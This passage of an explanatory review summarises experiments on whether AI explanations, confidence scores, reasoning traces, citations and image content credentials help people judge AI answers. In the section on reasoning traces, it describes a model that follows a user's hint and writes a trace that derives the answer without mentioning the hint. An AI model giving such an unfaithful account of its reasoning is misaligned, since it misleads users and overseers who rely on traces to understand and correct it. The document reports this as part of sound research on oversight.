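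On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 percent right and the AI got 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score got 89 percent, and those who also saw the highlighted words got 88 percent. Adding explanations to confidence scores didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. People became more willing to accept the AI's answer without becoming better at judging it, as in the invented 100-answer example at the start.

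For example, if a review has a cheerful opening and a damning last line, and the AI highlights the opening, the reader may not read further. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried highlighting the best evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People followed the AI's uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. This may be partly because the AI made some errors with high confidence, and participants saw evidence for only one answer in those cases.

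Showing people the whole model can also make errors harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some also saw the formula, with the weight on each input. People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at guessing the model's predictions, so they had understood it. They didn't follow its good predictions any more closely.

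The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected these prices less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. The note was better than the formula at helping people catch errors, but someone has to know which cases are unusual to write such a note.

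A more recent analysis of decisions about loans and job applications, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), combined data from 242 people who saw either attributions for the individual case or a more general summary of the model, such as a rule. When the AI was right, attributions raised the odds of a correct decision by 46 percent compared with the summaries, and high AI confidence nearly tripled the odds. When the AI was wrong and unsure, attributions appeared to reduce overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking and increase it among people who do. This difference is barely statistically significant and comes from only 133 decisions, so it is too uncertain to guide product design yet.

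### Haag's meta-analysis

Single experiments differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so a pooled estimate is more informative. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them used tasks with right and wrong answers and compared separate groups of people. Haag excluded studies in which the same people tried several versions, because participants could have improved through practice.

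Haag measured accuracy as the share of correct decisions and expressed each effect in standard deviations. Apart from a correction for small samples, the measure is:

g = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy without) / standard deviation

Here the standard deviation describes how much people's scores vary within a group.

| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
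| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same comparison, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same comparison, some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Same comparison, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Same comparison, feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Same comparison, example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
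| Same comparison, counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The comparison with no AI covers 4,589 participants, and the one with AI advice alone covers 7,706. Nearly all the benefit comes from the advice. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means about 70 percent of people with explained advice do better than the average person working alone. With an effect of 0.09, only about 54 percent do better than the average person with unexplained advice. In the beer-review task, where scores varied by about 5 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be roughly one extra correct judgement in 200.

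Even that may overstate the benefit of adding explanations. Haag graded each study's risk of bias with a standard tool from medical research, which covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whom they excluded and which results they chose to report. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The average benefit was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, and the differences between the three risk levels were statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

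Haag was lenient in counting a study as low risk if its only fault was the lack of a published analysis plan. The article also describes the effect in the middle group as significant, but its reported interval includes zero, so either the claim or the interval must be wrong. Neither problem affects the main pattern much, because the contrast between the low-risk and high-risk studies is clear without the middle group.

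The effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds of explanation. Attribution was the only kind whose interval was entirely above zero, but the other intervals are wide and overlap with it, so this doesn't show that attribution works better. The counterfactual studies are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. A developer choosing between the three has little reason to expect one to produce more accurate decisions than another.

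Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar estimate with much less data in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They found that explanations had an effect of 0.07 over AI advice alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They also estimated that the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. So explanations can help a lot in one task and hurt in another, even if their average effect is small. Haag describes an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how people weighed the available information and sometimes led them to worse decisions.

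Both meta-analyses measured overall accuracy, so some of the 0.09 could come from people accepting more answers from an AI that was more accurate than they were. An explanation with no content might raise accuracy in the same way.

### An experiment with opposing effects

An explanation might help people scrutinise advice but also make them trust it more, and the two effects could largely cancel out. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for this in an experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had altered to be right half the time. About half the participants also saw feature attributions. The researchers counted how often participants gave up a correct first judgement for the AI's wrong answer, which they called harmful reliance.

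Participants did this on an average of 1.0 of the 12 cars, and replaced a wrong judgement with a right answer from the AI on only 0.6. People who saw attributions found the AI more transparent. In the statistical model, higher perceived transparency was directly associated with less harmful reliance (−0.26). It was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome. Through these two factors, it was indirectly associated with more harmful reliance (+0.43). The net association was with more harmful reliance (+0.17).

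This account is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because the researchers randomly assigned only the attributions. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility by questionnaire after the task, and someone who had just followed the AI on several cars might call it competent to justify having done so. The attributions correlated only weakly with harmful reliance (0.105), and with 200 people a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant.

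Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance without helping people recognise when it is warranted. Consistent with this, perceived transparency had almost the same net association with helpful reliance (0.174) as with harmful reliance (0.173).

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The best reply to these results is that researchers have mostly tested explanations that don't help people check an answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. On this view, overreliance is a choice that designers can influence, and an explanation reduces it only by making checking much easier.

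They tested this in five experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI that picked the true exit of a maze from four candidates. In the first, some participants saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance, and people's decisions became more accurate.

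In the second experiment, the researchers gave the route in words ("left, left, up, right"). The written route contained the same information, but participants had to trace it square by square, and they overrelied about as much as people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

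People also overrelied less in the large mazes when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. If an AI errs on one maze in five, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents on average at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. With a very accurate AI that erred on one maze in fifty, checking would be worth at most 1 cent on average even at the higher rate, so an explanation would probably have to make checking almost effortless to reduce overreliance.

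Fok and Weld make a stronger claim. They argue that explanations let a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that the person can use them to verify the answer. To see why verification is so valuable, suppose a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and works out the answer alone when it isn't. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and the person alone in a share *h*, and their errors are unrelated, then together they are right in:

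a + (1 − a) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80 percent of the time and can tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones improves to 82 percent with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. With the same ability, a person who is right 50 percent of the time would improve to 90 percent with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. Without it, that second person could do no better on average than accept every answer and score 80 percent.

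Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's prediction, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did not outperform both, and in the remaining three they did so even without explanations. Fok and Weld were working from published results, which could have influenced their judgement of which explanations allowed verification. In a fairer test, people would rate how checkable each explanation is before anyone knows the results of the experiment.

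Their account helps explain why the kind of explanation made so little difference in Haag's analysis. A reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from the highlighted words "born in Ulm" if the text comes from a trusted source, but can't judge from highlighted words whether a film review is positive overall without reading the rest. The account also shows why an explanation that is easy to read may not improve accuracy. A bar chart of the most important inputs takes seconds to understand but gives the reader nothing to check the answer against.

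Mazes are close to ideal for this kind of checking, because finding a route through a large one is slow, while checking whether a highlighted line crosses any walls is quick. But a participant who sees the line cross a wall knows only that the AI's route is wrong, not which exit is right, and still has to solve the maze. The experiments were also designed so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, whereas a real system's explanation may not reveal its errors.

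Readers who can follow a mathematical proof can likewise check each step, even if they couldn't have found the proof themselves. For readers who can't follow it, the proof is about as useful as a bare assertion. Fok and Weld draw on research on group problem-solving, which found that members who can't solve a problem must still know enough to recognise a correct solution. A specialist may therefore be able to check an explanation that is useless to a non-expert.

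A medical risk score is much harder to check. Suppose a tool gives a patient a 20 percent chance of a heart attack within ten years, and attributes 6 points to blood pressure and 5 to smoking. The doctor may find these reasons sensible even if the figure is far too high or too low. The patient's outcome won't show whether the score was right either. If the patient has a heart attack, the score may still have been right, since a 20 percent risk means that about one in five such patients will have one.

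Fok and Weld make the same point with two identical loan applications. The AI gives both the same favourable prediction, then one borrower repays and the other defaults. If researchers grade reliance by outcomes, the bank was right to follow the AI on the first loan and wrong to follow it on the second, although it had no way to tell the applicants apart. The hit and false-acceptance rates used to measure how well people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice have this flaw whenever chance decides part of the outcome. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the human or the AI, given what was known at the time.

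An attribution can occasionally reveal that a medical prediction rests on something irrelevant, such as a mark outside the lung in a scan for lung cancer. It also lets a doctor notice input errors, such as a wrong blood pressure or a non-smoker recorded as a smoker. But to judge whether a predicted 20 percent risk of heart attack is about right, the doctor needs to know what share of past patients with that score went on to have one, and no explanation of a single patient's score includes that.

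## Reasoning traces, written justifications and citations

Chatbots usually explain their answers in prose. Readers can follow a written argument step by step, which they can't do with a chart of the most important inputs. Prose ought to make an answer easier to check for that reason, but whether it does depends partly on the kind of text.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit to pay for repainting, and it answers no. She might see any of the following with the answer.

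| Display | What the tenant sees | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Three pages that try out several rules, take a wrong turn and go back | The model generated it before the answer |
| Summary of the trace | Two sentences on which rules the model considered | A model condensed the raw trace |
| Written justification | An argument that faded paint is normal wear, which tenants don't pay for | A model wrote it after the answer, to support it |
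| Citation | A link to a housing authority's page on deposits | Someone other than the model wrote the page |

Only the citation leads to something the model did not write. The other three can look similar on screen, and products rarely make the difference obvious. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of the reasoning trace, whereas DeepSeek R1 shows the full trace.

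### Why a trace can be unfaithful

A trace can be unfaithful because nothing forces the text to record the calculation that produced the answer. Developers have models generate traces because this leads to better answers, and a trace can improve an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Suppose a user writes "I think it's B, but please check". The model may answer B because of the hint and still generate a trace that derives B from the facts without mentioning the hint. Readers tend to assume that the trace records how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues suspect that people see the familiar phrases of human problem-solving, infer that the model is reasoning as a person would, and conclude that its answer must be right. But they cite experiments that found only a loose connection between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer is.

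Readers also struggle to tell which text describes how a model reached its answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, one model answered science problems and another then wrote justifications for the answers. The justifications could not describe how the first model had worked, because the second had only the problem and the answer. Yet participants said that 83 percent of the justifications helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57 percent of the real traces. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Sharma and colleagues (2024) similarly found that people who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

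Unfaithfulness matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right. If the tenant can confirm each step from the housing rules to the conclusion, the argument holds however the model reached it. But someone who wants to know how the model will treat the next case, or whether something improper such as the tenant's surname influenced it, has good reason to care a lot about unfaithfulness. The experiments below mostly address the simpler question of whether these texts help people recognise right and wrong answers.

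### More trust, but no better answers

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on solving problems with traces, gave 559 participants in the United States ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem and could ask it as much as they liked. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw a full trace before each answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right only half the time.

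| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The group shown answers and the group shown summaries both used GPT-5, so differences between models don't affect the comparison. Summaries raised trust and made the chatbot more enjoyable to use, but they didn't help people solve more problems. The AI was wrong on five of the ten problems, so participants probably didn't trust it too little without the summaries.

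Full traces lowered the average score by about 0.7 problems, although the researchers had predicted that traces would help. But this group also used a different model. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its raw traces, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model. They had picked problems on which the two models scored the same, but the weaker model may well have handled people's follow-up questions worse.

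The full-trace group also had to wait for the trace to finish and then press a button to see the final answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so the harm from traces may be larger than it looks. That is possible, but participants could also have skipped the button and misread the model's conclusion from a long, rambling trace. The experiment shows that this combination of model, trace and button led to worse answers than GPT-5 alone, but it can't show how much of the drop came from the trace.

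Participants' descriptions of how they used the chatbot suggest one reason for the drop. In the full-trace group, 35 percent described using it as their main source of answers, compared with 28 percent of those who saw summaries. Only 21 percent of the full-trace group described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the AI's, compared with 29 percent of the summary group. Anyone who copied the AI would have scored 5, and the full-trace group's average was the closest to that score. About one in ten found the traces a burden, including a participant who asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

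All three groups overestimated their scores by around two problems, despite being offered a small bonus for an accurate estimate. People who said they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI overestimated slightly more than others (correlations of 0.15 to 0.18). An employer could not find careful checkers by asking people how careful they are.

### Right and wrong answers accepted

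Palod and colleagues separately counted the right and wrong answers that people accepted. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for each mistake. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different display. One display, which the researchers designed as a remedy, gave arguments both for and against the answer.

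The table gives the share of answers each group accepted. The last column gives d', which is calculated from those shares and measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Justification for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
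| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

These figures don't fit the paper's main claim about traces. Palod and colleagues call traces and justifications "persuasive but not informative" and write that both increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. That was true of the justifications, but people who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. On these figures, they were at least as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw arguments on both sides.

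The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, also counts against the claim. It was highest, at 47 percent, when participants saw only the answer, and was 42 percent when they also saw traces. Palod and colleagues attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge. That may be right, but all five groups had limited knowledge, and those given something to read with the answer had lower rates of false trust.

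The statistical analysis in the appendix compares each display only with the two-sided arguments, so it doesn't test whether people accept wrong answers more often with a trace than with the answer alone. Relative to people who saw both sides, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with a trace and 1.39 times as high with the answer alone, but neither difference was statistically clear. The odds were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided justification, and that difference was statistically clear.

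Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so every percentage in the table could be off by roughly 10 points either way, and the apparent benefit of traces could be due to chance. The experiment found no sign that traces made people accept more wrong answers, and weak signs that they helped. When people said they couldn't solve the problem, they judged 59 percent of answers correctly with a trace and 47 percent with the answer alone. When they said they might solve it with more time, the figures were 62 and 47 percent. When they said they already knew the answer, they did no better with a trace.

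Another of the later analyses gives more support to the worry about persuasion. Participants accepted 87 percent of the AI's answers when they said the trace had helped them understand its reasoning. The paper's figures imply that they accepted about 84 percent of the wrong answers in those cases, compared with about 22 percent when they had not found the trace helpful. Traces that make sense to the reader may therefore be the most dangerous kind. However, participants judged each answer before they rated its trace, which weakens this conclusion because someone who had just accepted an answer had a reason to call its trace helpful.

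Arguments on both sides gave the best protection against wrong answers. People who saw them accepted 57 percent of all answers, the same as the group with no explanation, but accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, so the arguments didn't simply make them sceptical. This is a better result than Bansal and colleagues got by highlighting evidence for both possible answers in product reviews, which made people follow uncertain advice less but didn't improve their accuracy. The result is still tentative. The gain in accuracy over showing the answer alone is statistically clear in the appendix's model, but a simpler comparison of the same percentages gives an interval from a 3-point loss to a 17-point gain.

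It is also unclear what readers learn from the arguments against an answer. In the paper's example, the AI has correctly solved a calculus problem, and the case against it lists mistakes a solver might make, such as mishandling a substitution. A reader who can't do the calculus can't tell whether the AI made any of them. Attaching such a list to every answer could lead people to reject many correct ones. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table but the AI were right 95 percent of the time, they would make the correct decision 72 percent of the time with the one-sided justification and 67 percent with the two-sided arguments. They would still catch more errors with the two-sided arguments.

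### What people know and the AI doesn't

Palod and colleagues chose readers who could hardly check the answers. Many professionals, however, have information about a case that the AI lacks, such as what a doctor learned from examining the patient or a caseworker from meeting the family. An explanation might help them by showing what the AI left out.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards whether the candidate was the right hire. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. Participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then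 decided again, with a small payment for each correct choice.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra rating for the human | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

"Trust" in the paper's title means this agreement, which is closer to what other studies call reliance. People in every group sensibly followthe AI less once they knew more than it did. The drop was smaller among those who saw reasoning, and the extra rating improved their accuracy by 2 or 3 points less than it did for people who saw none. The length of the reasoning made hardly any difference to agreement, so shortening it would not have solved the problem.

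The smaller gain in the groups that saw the AI's reasoning may be partly due to their higher starting accuracy, which left less room for improvement. When people and the AI had the same information, seeing the reasoning slightly improved accuracy because the AI was the better judge. The difference in agreement is harder to explain this way, since it appeared when participants knew that the AI lacked the most important fact.

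This experiment did not use raw traces. The longer version was a justification written to look like a trace. Chen and colleagues asked a model to read a real trace and write three reasons supporting the final decision, in the style of someone still working it out. Real traces often include doubts and abandoned ideas, which might have made participants more cautious. But commercial summaries may also leave out such doubts, so the result could apply to many of the products people use.

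None of the reasons mentioned personality fit, because the AI had no information about it. A participant could have agreed with every reason and still have needed to overrule the conclusion. Chart readers in the comprehension test by Xuan and colleagues similarly had trouble noticing what an explanation left out.

### Errors in the reasoning

People miss gaps in an AI's reasoning even when asked to look for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each read one AI judgement, with step-by-step reasoning, about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short story was morally acceptable. In some cases the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the story. The researchers asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

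| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should be there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have seen the gap and thought the step too obvious to mention, in which case the results understate how many noticed it. Asking participants directly about errors probably inflated detection by more than this, since nobody asks chatbot users to look for errors in each answer.

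People who missed a planted error trusted the AI almost as much as people whose text had no error (3.1 versus 3.2), while those who caught one trusted it much less (2.0). This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people care about the errors they notice, and that the main difficulty is noticing them.

Missing steps also seem to be the most common flaw in practice. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to examine reasoning from six models and found missing steps in 56 to 68 percent of the texts. Human reviewers agreed with 92 percent of the judgements they checked, but the exact rate of missing steps depends on what counts as a necessary step. Asking a second model to check the reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because a model told to look for missing steps found 90 percent of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound texts.

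The same experiment varied how confident the reasoning sounded. Participants said they had found an error in 50 percent of texts with words such as "perhaps", 47 percent with neutral wording, and 41 percent with words such as "definitely". The paper describes this as confidence suppressing detection, but the averages appear to include texts without a planted flaw, because participants flagged flawed texts 58 percent of the time on average. Some of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms, and confident wording may not have made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

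The layout of a trace may also affect whether people find its errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats on 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. They used GPT-5 to produce reasoning for arithmetic, factual and logic problems, with a single error planted in some of the texts. Each participant checked the reasoning for one problem in all six formats, shown in random order.

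| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct text | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 8% | 96% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19% | 57% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 21% | 91% |
| A general template, then filled in | 14% | 17% | 52% |
| The most common of several attempts | 0% | 13% | 73% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 13% | 60% |

The remaining participants saw no difference between the formats. People slightly preferred reasoning with a plan, but they were much better at finding errors in plain steps. They also rated plain steps the easiest to understand and the most worth relying on. Most votes for the format that made errors easiest to locate went to the series of smaller problems, where participants raised the most false alarms.

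The false alarms are weak evidence, because each format had at most 50 judgements and only some of those were of correct text. The gap between 8 and 21 percent is probably a difference of two or three people. The gap in locating errors, 96 against 57 percent, is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few people. But each format needed its own planted error, and some errors may have been easier to see. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so a mistake in one version could stand out against the others. A designer could reasonably conclude that plain steps are a good default, but not that plans make errors harder to find in general.

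Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, and they agreed only modestly in every format. In the two formats that set out a plan or a template before the solution, around four in ten responses identified no point where the reasoning changed direction. Readers who can't tell which step matters don't know where to check first, even when headings and numbered plans show how the text is organized.

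### Flawed reasoning behind a right answer

An error in the reasoning isn't always a reason to reject the answer, because a model can produce a bad argument for a correct conclusion. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each read six answers to factual questions, with either sound or flawed reasoning. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning placed Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, but still led to the correct answer that it is not on the West Coast.

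Participants accepted 94 percent of answers with sound reasoning and 86 percent of answers with flawed reasoning. If the other questions were like the Miami example, the answers were correct even when the reasoning was flawed, so the second figure doesn't show overreliance, and the people who rejected those answers were mistaken. Their mistake was understandable, since placing Miami in California is a good reason to doubt a system. People who already know where Miami is can also ignore the reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about questions that readers can't answer for themselves.

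The researchers also ended some of the reasoning with a sentence about how certain the model was of its thinking. People accepted 96 percent of answers when this sentence expressed high certainty, 91 percent when there was no such sentence, and 84 percent when it expressed hesitancy. The 12-point gap between certain and hesitant is larger than the 8-point gap between sound and flawed reasoning. Yet the sentence was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound, so it gave people no information about which answers to doubt.

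Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or only when people pressed a button. Only 22 or 23 people saw each version, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Many participants commented that they used the reasoning to check the AI's logic, and some became wary when the reasoning didn't match the answer. Several asked for a short summary that they could expand into the full text.

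### Sources and visible inconsistencies

Readers who can't judge an argument may still be able to check its sources or notice inconsistencies in it. Kim and colleagues tested this with general knowledge questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and inconsistencies in what the model wrote reduced reliance on incorrect answers.

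Inconsistencies also affected readers in the other experiments. Readers in Park and colleagues' study caught contradictions far more often than missing steps, and Sun and colleagues' participants distrusted reasoning that didn't match its answer. Non-experts can use contradictions as a warning because they can see that two statements conflict without knowing which one is true. But the warning isn't reliable, because a model that writes more coherently will contradict itself less often. If its answers don't improve at the same rate, many errors will remain with fewer contradictions to alert readers.

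Sources could reduce reliance on wrong answers. People might open the link and find that the page doesn't support the answer, or the link might make them more careful by reminding them that the claim can be checked. A justification can't do either, because it comes from the same kind of system as the answer and can share its mistakes.

A link could reassure people who never open it. A tenant might ask a chatbot whether a landlord can charge for repainting, see a housing authority's name under the answer, and assume that the authority agrees. But the page might not exist, might be about another country's law, or might contradict the answer. The link is only a claim about a source, and the tenant would have to open the page to check it.

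To separate these possibilities, researchers could show people the same answers with no link, a relevant link or an irrelevant one, and record who opens it. If people who left an irrelevant link unopened still trusted the answer more than people shown no link, the link's presence alone would be persuading them. If the benefit appeared only among people who opened relevant links, the task would be to get more people to open them. If the effort of checking deters people, as the maze experiments suggest, few will open a link to a 40-page document, and more will open one that leads to the sentence that settles the question.

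The chatbots in Biswas and Lin's sample appealed to authority far more often than they gave a link, so many of their answers left readers with nothing to open. A phrase like "studies show that" sounds like a citation, but readers can't tell from it which studies are meant or what they found. When links are clearly visible, as in the experiment with medical questions described earlier, many people do check them.

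## Content credentials and what they lead viewers to believe

A content credential helps viewers trace a photograph to its source, much as a citation does for a chatbot's answer. Software can check most of a credential automatically, which it can't do for a citation. Viewers still need to know what the software has checked, and experiments suggest that many don't.

### How software makes, updates and checks a credential

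Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the C2PA standard.

1. The camera writes a record of the picture's origin, such as the device, the time and perhaps the place.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it, and adds the hash to the record. This ties the record to the file.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key. A certificate, which works like an identity card for the key, shows whose key it is. The standard calls the signed record a manifest.
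4. It stores the manifest in the picture file, online, or both.
5. A picture editor crops the photograph in software that also supports the standard. The software adds a second manifest, which records the crop, contains a new hash and refers back to the first. It signs this manifest with its own key.
6. A reader opens the picture on a website that displays credentials. The site's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the signer on a list of approved ones.

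If the editor had used a program that doesn't support the standard, the crop would have changed the file without updating the record. The hash would no longer match, and the reader would see a warning even though nobody had been dishonest. According to C2PA's guidance for designers, this is likely to happen often until more software supports the standard.

Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that re-encoding a file and most ways of uploading it also remove the manifest. Developers can guard against this by embedding an invisible code, called a watermark, in the picture. Software can find a copy of the manifest online using either the watermark or a fingerprint, which is a code calculated from what the picture looks like.

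### What a valid credential establishes

A valid credential shows that the holder of a particular key signed its record, and that neither the record nor the protected parts of the file have changed since. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a valid credential "trusted" if its signer is on the coalition's approved list. A reader who sees "trusted" beside a photograph could easily think the word describes the photograph.

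Neither result shows that the scene is what it appears to be. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) says that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true". The report comes from Microsoft, which helped to found the coalition. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* describe someone photographing an AI-generated image with a camera that supports the standard. The camera will sign the photograph and record when and where it was taken, but it can't detect that the subject is an AI image.

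A person may have entered some of the information in the record. If a photographer types in the wrong town, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the entry since. C2PA therefore advises designers to distinguish entries "Recorded by the capture device" from those "Entered by the creator". The displayed name can also mislead viewers, because it often belongs to whoever exported the file, who may not have taken the picture or own the rights to it.

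A valid content credential does not always mean that the whole file is unaltered. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard lets signers exclude parts of a file, such as its location data, from the hash. The paper also reports weaknesses in how the standard handles timestamps and withdrawn certificates, and cases in which two checking tools disagreed about the same image. One image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed.

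Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the C2PA standard for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. C2PA points buyers to its conformance programme, which 54 products had passed by May 2026, but Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products. These flaws matter a lot in court, but the bigger problem for ordinary viewers is probably that even a perfect signature does not verify the caption.

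### Four levels of detail

C2PA's design guidance recommends showing credentials at four levels, so that people can stop at whichever one suits them.

| Level | What it shows | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An icon or a few words, with a warning if a check has failed | Everyone, at a glance |
| 2 | A short summary with the signer, the time of signing and how the file began | Typical viewers |
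| 3 | The full history, including edits and the files that went into the picture | Viewers who want to explore |
| 4 | Every technical detail, usually in a separate tool | Journalists, forensic experts and lawyers |

The guidance tells designers to give people information so they can judge a file's authenticity for themselves, rather than make definitive claims about it. It also presents the icon's similarity to symbols such as the copyright sign as an advantage, saying that this gives the icon "a level of trust and authority". These aims conflict, because someone who sees only the icon may trust it without having any of the information needed to judge the file.

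The third level's list of edits doesn't show which of them matter. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph of France's World Cup-winning football team that seemed to show Black players placed in the second row. Someone had cropped out the front row, where other Black players were. A credential might record that edit as "cropped", just as it would if someone had removed an empty strip of sky. C2PA suggests highlighting where a picture was changed, which would help in some cases, but a viewer would still need to see what the crop had removed.

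### A social media feed with and without credentials

Feng and colleagues tested credentials on 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, with funding from C2PA. Participants saw nine posts in an imitation of Twitter. They rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted each image or video to give reliable information and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts again, this time with an icon that opened a panel showing each file's history.

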